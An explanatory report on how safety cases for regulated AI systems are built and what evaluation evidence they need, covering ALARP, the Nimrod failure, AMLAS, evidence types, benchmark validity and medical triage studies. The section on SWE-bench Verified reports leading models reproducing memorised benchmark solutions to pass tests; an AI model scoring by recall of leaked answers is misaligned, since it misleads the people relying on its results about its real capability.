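# The evaluation evidence a safety case for a regulated AI system needs

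## What is a safety case, and where is one required for AI?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start a reactor or put a new train into service. A regulator or another independent reviewer then examines it. The method developed in Britain's nuclear, chemical and offshore oil industries. Railways, military aviation and carmakers adopted it later, and regulators and researchers are now applying it to AI.

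Before safety cases, a company mostly showed that its equipment was safe by showing that it had followed the design rules. A safety case has to be about outcomes instead, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. A developer who has met every clause of a standard and run every recommended test still has to explain why the system is safe enough, and the reviewer presumes that it is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

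Not all dangerous work needs a safety case. The British armed forces' safety policy, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), covers simple and routine activities with ordinary risk assessments and written procedures, and reserves safety cases for systems that are complex, novel or uncertain. Most AI systems in regulated work would meet at least one of those criteria, because even their developers have little detailed understanding of how a trained model reaches its outputs.

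### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that the author undertakes to show, for instance that nuclear fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results, engineering calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions. ONR does not require a particular layout, but many authors draw the case as a tree, with one broad claim at the top and narrower claims beneath it.

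An insulin pump is a small example. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds the top of the tree for the pump from three hazards. In the version below, the claims follow Hawkins, and the evidence lines are examples of what a manufacturer might supply.

```
CLAIM: The insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use
|
|  ARGUMENT: these are all the credible hazards, and the risk
|  from each is as low as reasonably practicable
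|
+-- CLAIM: The risk of dangerously low blood sugar is that low
|      EVIDENCE: tests for overdosing
|
+-- CLAIM: The risk of dangerously high blood sugar is that low
|      EVIDENCE: tests of the blocked-tube alarm
|
+-- CLAIM: The risk of infection is that low
       EVIDENCE: sterility tests, instructions for changing parts
```

The top claim follows only if all three lower claims hold and the list of hazards is complete. The top claim must also be precise, so Hawkins defines each vague term by reference to a document. "The pump" is the model in a particular design document, "routine use" is the use described in the user's guide, and the hazards are those in the manufacturer's hazard log.

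A **hazard** is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. An autopilot that pitches an aircraft's nose down without a command has created a hazard, even if nobody is hurt. Because the definition includes the surroundings, nobody can list the hazards of a piece of software on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. This is difficult for AI models that developers sell for general use, because the eventual surroundings are unknown.

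The **operating domain** is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which the author claims safety. For the pump, it is routine use. For a driverless car, engineers call it the operational design domain, and it might be driving in one city, below a certain speed, when there is no snow. Evidence from inside the domain is little help in predicting what happens outside it.

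An **acceptance criterion** is the level of risk or performance, fixed in advance, that the evidence must show the system has met. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe the system is (for example, a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour) from how sure the assessors are of that figure. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty, which may be tolerable for a warehouse robot but is a poor basis for flying passengers.

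### How safe is safe enough?

In Britain the usual criterion is that risk should be **as low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP, which comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Under the Ministry of Defence policy, a risk is ALARP once the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose an extra alarm on the insulin pump costs £50,000 and would prevent harm that an economist values at £40,000. ALARP probably requires the alarm even though it costs more than the benefit, because £50,000 is not grossly disproportionate to £40,000. How large the disproportion has to be is a matter of judgement, with no agreed multiplier.

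A risk can be ALARP and still be high, so the same policy has a separate test for whether the risk is tolerable. Above an upper boundary, only exceptional circumstances such as combat or saving a life can justify the risk. Below a lower boundary, the risk is so small that nobody needs to give a detailed demonstration. ALARP arguments matter mostly for risks between the two.

Carmakers more often speak of the **absence of unreasonable risk**. The phrase comes from ISO 26262, their standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. There, "unreasonable" means unacceptable by the moral standards of the society concerned, so the writer of a safety case has to replace it with something measurable. Buhl and colleagues do this in an illustrative case for a general-purpose AI model, where they count a risk as unacceptable if the system has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an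 event that kills at least 1,000 people. This threshold makes the claim easy to state, but it is unclear whether any existing test could support it.

The most intuitive criterion is that a new system should be **at least as safe as the human or system it replaces**. Whether a system meets this criterion can depend on the baseline. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so it is much harder to be as safe as a careful, sober driver. The public may also want the new system to be safer than what it replaces. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the tolerable risk of death from an autonomous vehicle has been put at a hundredth of that from a human driver. They cite no study for the figure, so it suggests that people tolerate less risk from autonomous vehicles but doesn't reliably show how much less.

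These criteria can give different results for the same machine. A driverless car that crashes exactly as often as a good human driver passes the comparison but fails ALARP if a cheap additional sensor would prevent a tenth of those crashes. A safety case therefore has to state its criterion before the evidence is collected, or its author can pick whichever one the evidence satisfies.

### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

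The disaster most closely associated with safety cases is the fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. The night shift started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. The British government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and in 1990 he recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator.

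The idea of a safety case is older than the Piper Alpha fire, and Hawkins traces it through the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974. Cullen added a reason for using it across a whole varied industry. Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms in the decade after Piper Alpha, recounts that reasoning in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production ships carry different risks, many installations are one of a kind, and rule-writers could never have kept pace with the technology. Cullen therefore kept some fixed rules and added a duty for operators to argue that their installations were safe. Buhl and colleagues make much the same argument for AI, where methods of testing and protection change faster than legislation.

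It is hard to establish whether the change saved lives, because major disasters are rare and nobody can count the ones that safety cases prevented. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Vectra also reported that some companies were examining their operations in a structured way for the first time. Wilkinson helped to develop those rules, so he is not a neutral source, but Buhl and colleagues similarly report that there is little hard data and that practitioners mostly think safety cases work.

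The best-known safety case failure involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees in a bay with no automatic fire suppression, a danger the aircraft's safety case had missed.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which was published in 2009. According to passages from it in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years. In the same passages, Haddon-Cave concludes that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and wrote a case that confirmed that assumption.

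In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the ministry had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated. Haddon-Cave called the method invaluable and wanted to keep it. He recommended that the ministry bring the work back in-house, give front-line staff a major role in it, and rename the documents "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The forces kept the method, and a current manual for military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, presents the Nimrod case as a collection of pitfalls.

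### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, thinks the problem is more fundamental than one badly run project. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The bias gets worse when they start work after the design is finished, because by then an unwelcome finding is expensive. In *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, an MIT Energy Initiative talk on offshore drilling, Leveson used Nimrod as her example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

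Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York and defend the method, reject some of the criticisms but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. If so, an author's good intentions won't be enough, and the remedy has to come from how people build and check a case.

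One remedy is review by an outsider with the power to reject the safety case. Wilkinson argues that British and Australian offshore law relies on rigorous challenge by the regulator for this reason, and that Leveson's paper pays too little attention to that challenge. But the remedy depends on the quality of the challenger. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance, and an outsider who does the same is as likely to approve a bad case as a good one.

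The other remedy is to have a safety case's authors look for **defeaters**, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby, who name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in making a safety case, want authors to record defeaters in the case next to the claims they threaten. Before the case is finished, the authors must either refute each defeater with its own argument or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They should also ask how well each piece of evidence fits the opposite claim. The Nimrod's 30 years of service then look like weaker evidence of safety, since an aircraft with a rare but fatal fault could easily have the same record.

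Hawkins shows the procedure on the insulin pump. Going through the tree, he raises five challenges:

- The design document may not match the pump as manufactured. The maker answers with evidence about who wrote and checked the document.
- Users might modify the pump. Tests showing that it is tamper-proof refute this.
- Users might not follow the guide. The case now needs training records and audits, which will exist only once the pump is in use.
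- The hazard log may be incomplete. The maker has to justify how it compiled the log, and set up a way for users to report new hazards.
- Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials, and the log does not mention this. The challenge succeeds, and the tree gains a fourth branch.

The fourth branch is the sort of thing the Nimrod team failed to find. The search is weakest when there is no earlier experience to draw on. The allergy was found because other pumps had been in use for years, and a new kind of AI system may have no such predecessors. Hawkins offers the pump as an illustration and leaves trials on real projects to later work, so we don't yet know how much bias the procedure removes in practice.

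### Where the law asks for one

Laws on AI fall into roughly three groups. Some require a safety case by name. Others require most of its parts, such as a risk assessment, test results and technical files, but not a single argument that connects them; the table calls these near equivalents. Under the rest, developers can choose whether to write a safety case.

| Field | Status | What the rules ask for |
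|---|---|---|
| Driving | Required in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety case from the manufacturer of the automated driving system |
| Medicine | Required for health software in England; near equivalent under most medical-device law | A clinical safety case in England; a risk-management file for devices |
| Nuclear power | Required in Britain | An adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, with or without AI; ONR also expects the case to disclose any use of AI in preparing it |
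| High-risk systems in the EU | Near equivalent, once these duties of the AI Act apply | Risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
| General-purpose models | Voluntary | No safety case, though the EU requires risk assessments for the most capable models |

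## What evidence does a safety case for an AI system need?

Much of the evidence in a safety case for ordinary software comes from tracing each requirement to the code that meets it. If an autopilot must hold its altitude, an engineer can point to the lines of code that do this, read them and test them. An AI component learns its behaviour from data, so no such lines exist. Its safety case needs other evidence, much of it about the data.

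### Why the usual software evidence falls short

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional assurance of critical systems into eight steps. In the early steps, engineers describe the system's surroundings, look for hazards and set safety requirements. Later they specify how the system will work and verify that the finished product meets the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures of verification have not caused any accident to a modern aircraft, even though verification relies mostly on code review, automated analysis and testing. The accidents came from poor requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

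Machine learning makes even the otherwise reliable steps unreliable. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the nuclear regulator ONR, says that the training data takes the place of a detailed specification. A developer can write "find the people in this picture", but can't write a rule that gives the right answer for every possible picture. A developer who could write that rule could program it directly, without AI.

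A model may learn something from its data that the developer never intended. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to detect abnormalities in X-rays. If most of the abnormal X-rays come from one hospital, and the hospital's name appears on the images, the model may learn to look for the name. It would then score well on X-rays from the same collection and fail elsewhere.

Testing can't fully replace the missing specification. Suppose a thermostat should turn on the heating below 18 degrees. A tester tries 17.9 and 18.1, and can assume that 5 and 10 will also work because the code treats every temperature below 18 the same way. With a learned model, the tester may not know where the boundaries are, and the model may fail far from any of them.

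AI systems are also harder to repair than conventional software. After fixing a conventional bug, engineers can often retest only the parts that the fix affects. Retraining a model to correct one error can change its response to any input, and even changing the order of the training data can produce a significantly different model. Adelard therefore expects most changes to require complete retesting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, so the application's owner might not know that the evidence is out of date.

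### From a hazard to a test

The best-developed replacement for tracing code is AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Developers build the safety case as they build the model, and may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

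*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector for a driverless car. The table simplifies the example.

| Level | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed |
| System requirement | The car misses no more than an agreed number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
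| Requirement on the AI component | The detector finds any stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames |
| Requirement on the model | The model scores at least 0.90 for accuracy, in all the listed weather and lighting |
| Data requirement | The images show UK signs, with correct labels, in every realistic combination of conditions |
| Test | The model reaches 0.90 on difficult images that its developers have not used |

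The safety case must explain why each row follows from the one above it. The agreed number of missed signs might come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers then work out how many signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles and how many video frames it needs to recognise one. The 80 metres comes from the car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues also require the detector to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames and to place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

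The 95 per cent requirement has to hold for each sign separately. A detector that finds 95 out of 100 signs in every frame and never finds the other five would meet the requirement on average, but the car would drive through five junctions. The 1 per cent limit on false detections is also looser than it seems, because at 30 frames per second it allows a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car can ignore most of these by requiring a detection in several frames, but that won't help with an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

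The accuracy score in the fourth row is mean average precision. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs, so good results on one part can hide bad results on another. The developers must show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets all three requirements on the component. This step may be the weakest in the argument, because Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

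The conditions determine how much data the developers need. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of background light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developers need images of every combination that could occur.

For verification, the method requires a separate set of images, which people independent of the developers collect and manage. This set should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. Testers can also thicken the fog step by step until the score drops below 0.90, then check whether fog that thick occurs in the operating domain. Finally, they repeat the tests on the car's computer, which may run a compressed, less accurate version of the model.

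Work on the safety case continues after release. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, use in clinics revealed a hazard the designers had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say their work is not primarily about large language models. Other teams have used AMLAS for emergency braking and for treating sepsis, which suggests that it is practical, but nobody has yet shown that it makes systems safer.

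### The system around the model

A good stop-sign detector doesn't make a safe car. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place the model inside a larger case, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four linked parts:

- The ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. It would fail if one group carried all the risk and got none of the benefit.
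- The system argument covers the whole product in its surroundings, including its operators, monitors and backups.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers a component such as the stop-sign detector. This is where AMLAS fits.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. A case needs it only if the product uses such a model.

A satellite that detects wildfires shows why the system argument matters. Its safety requirements are to find 95 per cent of the active fires it images, locate each to within 200 metres, and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must also raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. An accurate model alone can't meet the three-hour limit, because the delay also depends on when the satellite passes overhead and how quickly people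 forward the alert.

Habli and colleagues also describe a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can be dangerous. The original model recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers retrained the model with information about the change in dose and a penalty for large changes, and the rate fell to 8 per cent.

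This is good evidence that a hazard analysis can improve a model, but weaker evidence that the model is safe, since 8 per cent is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. Someone has to decide what rate is acceptable and show that patients do well at that rate.

### Seven families of evidence

AMLAS is a guide to where a case needs evidence. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, address what kinds of evidence exist. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families. One of them appears as "model-based" in their abstract and "risk-based" in a list in the main text. Both names refer to calculations from a model of the risk, rather than to the AI model. The stop-sign detector shows what each family can support:

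- Empirical evidence comes from tests, simulated attacks and studies with users. It can support a claim about behaviour in the conditions tested, such as how often the detector finds signs in light rain. It is weak for conditions that nobody tested.
- Comparative evidence sets the system against a human or another system on the same task. It can support a claim that the detector is no worse than a human driver. If nobody has shown that the baseline is safe, "no worse" may not be good enough.
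- Risk-based evidence is a calculation of how likely harm is, for instance from the chance of missing a sign and the chance that another car is crossing. It can support a claim that risk is below a numerical limit. The answer may be badly wrong if an assumption is, such as that two safeguards fail independently.
- Expert evidence is structured judgement by qualified people. It helps where data is scarce, as with a claim that the list of hazards is complete. Experts with similar backgrounds may all miss the same thing.
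- Formal evidence is mathematical proof. It can support a claim that something never happens under stated assumptions, for example that the car never exceeds a set speed whatever the detector reports. Paterson and colleagues say that current methods can't handle many of the neural networks used in industry.
- Operational evidence comes from logs and incident reports in real use. It can support a claim that the safeguards still work. It arrives too late for the first release, and may not apply after an update.
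- Mechanistic evidence comes from studying the inside of the model. It can support a claim about causes, such as that the detector responds to the sign and not to the junction behind it. Researchers understand only part of what happens inside large networks, and a plausible explanation may be wrong.

These families are most useful together. A test can show that the detector works in fog, a proof can show that the car slows down when the camera fails, and field data can show whether either matters on real roads. In practice, authors rely heavily on tests. Roughly 40 of the 112 studies explicitly use empirical evidence, while six use mechanistic evidence.

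Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses in these studies. Many compare a system with a baseline without defining how good the baseline is or how large a difference is acceptable. Many don't report whether their evidence is independent, recent or reproducible. At most 10 per cent connect their claims to monitoring after release.

Their own case study shows how easily comparative evidence can be used to support too broad a claim. A government normally had two people score each supplier's tender, and a pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. There were no correct scores to check against, so the researchers measured how consistent the two reviewers were. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency was 3.0 per cent for two humans and 2.8 per cent for a human with the AI. The researchers concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the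 old one on the relevant measures.

The inconsistency figures support a much narrower claim. If the percentages count tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Two reviewers can also agree on the same wrong score. The acceptance threshold is also a problem, because the paper defines it as a limit of 5 per cent on the *difference* between the two processes but compares it with the AI pair's total of 2.8 per cent. As defined, the threshold would allow inconsistency to rise from 3 to 8 per cent. A reviewer of the safety case should ask for a tighter limit and for results on real tenders.

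### Three tests for a data set

Most of these families depend on data, so a flaw in the data can undermine several at once. Adelard proposes that a safety case justify the training and test data on three grounds: relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. The data in the stop-sign example can fail on each of these grounds.

Relevance means that the data suits the intended use. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain. The data fails the relevance requirement because it contains signs that British roads don't have. The developers can remove those images, but the rest still show traffic driving on the right, with many signs on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in Britain.

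Integrity means that the data is correct and trustworthy. In the example, each label must enclose the whole stop sign, even if a branch hides part of it. A data set would fail if some staff drew the box around only the visible part, because the detector would learn the wrong size and position. Paterson and colleagues guard against this by training the staff and checking a random sample of labels.

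Sufficiency and completeness mean that there is enough data and that it covers the operating domain. The German images also fail to meet these criteria, because too few of them show heavy rain. The developers add synthetic images to fill the gap, but this raises a new doubt about relevance, because artificial rain may not affect a camera in the same way as real rain.

Every source of data involves a trade-off. Real data from the intended use is the most representative, but it contains few accidents and equipment faults, when safety often matters most. Commercial and open-source collections are larger, but they come from other settings and may have unclear origins. Simulations can produce as many rare events as developers want, but they always simplify the world. Adelard thinks it will be hard to justify a model trained only on simulated data, and sees simulation mainly as a supplement.

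An ordinary test may not reveal any of these failures. Developers often split one data set into two parts, train the model on one and test it on the other. If all the images come from Germany, the model can get an excellent score without anyone learning how it performs in Britain. The safety case therefore needs to justify the test data separately from the training data, and ideally the two should come from different sources.

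### The evaluation infrastructure

Most developers cannot produce all of this evidence alone, so they rely on shared test sets, tools, standards and outside evaluators. These make up the evaluation infrastructure. Nobody rates its components on a common scale, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Component | Claim it serves | Usual supplier | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis methods | The case covers all the credible hazards | Manufacturers and operators, with safety engineers | High for conventional systems; researchers are still adapting them to AI |
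| Test sets and benchmarks | The model performs well enough on the task | Developers, universities, data companies | Medium: many exist, but few match a particular operating domain |
| Reference standards | The answers used for scoring are right | Panels of experts, trained labellers | High for simple objects such as signs; low where experts disagree |
| Test environments | The system copes with rare or dangerous situations | Developers, simulation companies, test tracks | Medium: widely used, but hard to match to real conditions |
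| Formal verification tools | A stated property always holds | Universities, specialist companies | High for some conventional software; low for large neural networks |
| Interpretability tools | The developers know why the model behaves as it does | AI companies, universities | Low: explanations are partial |
| In-service monitoring | The system is still safe after release and updates | Operators and manufacturers | Low to medium: few published AI cases connect it to their claims |
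| Standards and methods such as AMLAS | The developers took the right steps | Standards bodies, universities | Medium: recent, and strongest for narrow models |
| Independent evaluators | The evidence stands up to outside checks | Regulators, consultancies, government institutes | High for conventional software; for AI, often limited to testing from the outside |
| Software for updating safety cases | The case matches the current version of the system | Researchers, specialist companies | Low: mostly proposals and prototypes |

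## When does a benchmark score support a safety claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. Benchmark scores are often the first evidence about a new language model, because running a benchmark is much quicker and cheaper than running a trial with users.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that advises people whether to see a doctor. Its model has scored 90 per cent on questions from medical licensing exams, and the company wants to use this score to support the claim that the chatbot's users will seek the right care. It has to show that:

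- the questions are a fair sample of the operating domain
- the scoring is right, so that good answers earn marks and bad ones don't
- the model did not see the questions during training
- the exam measures the property on which safety depends
- the average does not hide a few dangerous errors.

A serious doubt about any of these is a defeater for the claim, however high the score. Whether the exam measures the right property is a question of **construct validity**, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

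### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them down to 522 with a keyword search and a small language model. Then 29 experts reviewed those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark, and answered the same 21 questions about each.

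| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used error bars or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was easy to get. This can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a maths exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with awkward numbers.

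The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish themselves and those in specialist journals, which probably include many medical ones. But the way the reviewers filled in their forms is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16 per cent for basic statistics.

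The review recommends that benchmark makers define what they are measuring, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity. The researchers apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They judge it generally valid for school maths, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. A score that is good evidence for a narrow claim can therefore be poor evidence for a broader one.

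### Do the tasks represent real use?

Tests of online symptom checkers show how an unrepresentative sample can become standard practice. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* reports that the first systematic study, in 2015, used 45 written cases from textbooks and similar sources. Fifteen were emergencies, 15 needed a doctor but not urgently, and 15 needed only self-care. Most later studies have followed the same procedure. Real users are unlikely to divide equally among these groups, so the average score on such a set doesn't predict how often a symptom checker will be right in use.

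Written cases also skip a large part of a doctor's job, because someone has already picked out the relevant symptoms and put them in order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. A benchmark that starts with a finished case doesn't test whether the model can get that history from a patient.

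Models seem to be much weaker at diagnosing patients by questioning them. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models worked through 60 difficult cases by questioning the same simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The physicians diagnosed 48 per cent correctly and the models about 27 per cent. The physicians asked questions that would distinguish between likely diagnoses, whereas the models tended to ask generic screening questions and were easily misled by patients who explained themselves badly.

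### Is the scoring right?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the tool had advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of emergencies. Some of the patients it told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours had a dangerous complication of diabetes or were close to respiratory failure.

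In the test, the tool had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 basic cases to six other models in several formats. On the four clear emergencies, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 per cent. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a letter, it was 21 per cent.

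Much of this difference comes from the scale, which had no option for same-day care. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had advised the patient to get care the same day. The scorers had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose the less urgent one.

In an asthma case, the free-text format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words, and in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Since the effect varies by model and case, no simple adjustment can correct for it.

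Fraile Navarro and colleagues also asked a physician to review 15 disputed answers. In every case, the physician agreed with at least one of the automatic scorers about what the model had recommended. But the care that the physician thought appropriate fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six cases. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but it suggests that some of the "errors" were disagreements with the reference standard. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems have no stable set of right answers, so evaluators have to use substitutes such as expert consensus.

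A regulator therefore shouldn't treat 52 per cent as a stable estimate of how often tools like ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was not available in Australia.

### Contamination and saturation

**Contamination** happens when test items, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. **Saturation** happens when the leading models all score near the top of a test, and the remaining differences between their scores depend more on flaws in the test than on the models. SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard test of AI programming, had both problems.

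Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug report from an open-source project. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by asking software engineers to remove bad problems from an earlier benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently, and 500 problems remained.

OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were the cause, the company audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about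 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that had never seen the solutions could hardly have scored much above 84 per cent.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, produced the original fix word for word, with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out.

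These two flaws make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that solves the problem without having seen the answer fails, while a model that has memorized the answer passes. A higher score may therefore reflect more contamination.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's problems were broken too. By then the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the problems were sound, the top model must have passed many broken ones, perhaps because some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

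Expert review before release is not enough, since three experts had approved every flawed problem in SWE-bench Verified. Software benchmarks are also relatively easy to audit, because an engineer can run the code. A safety case that relies on public medical or legal exam questions has the same risk of contamination, and its authors may find it harder to spot the bad questions.

### A good model with a real user

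Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led the most direct test of whether a model's score predicts how well people do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in Britain to act out written medical scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

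The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
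| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using the models (1.76 times the odds) | No significant difference from people using the models |

Information got lost at two points. First, users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Second, users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of which were correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

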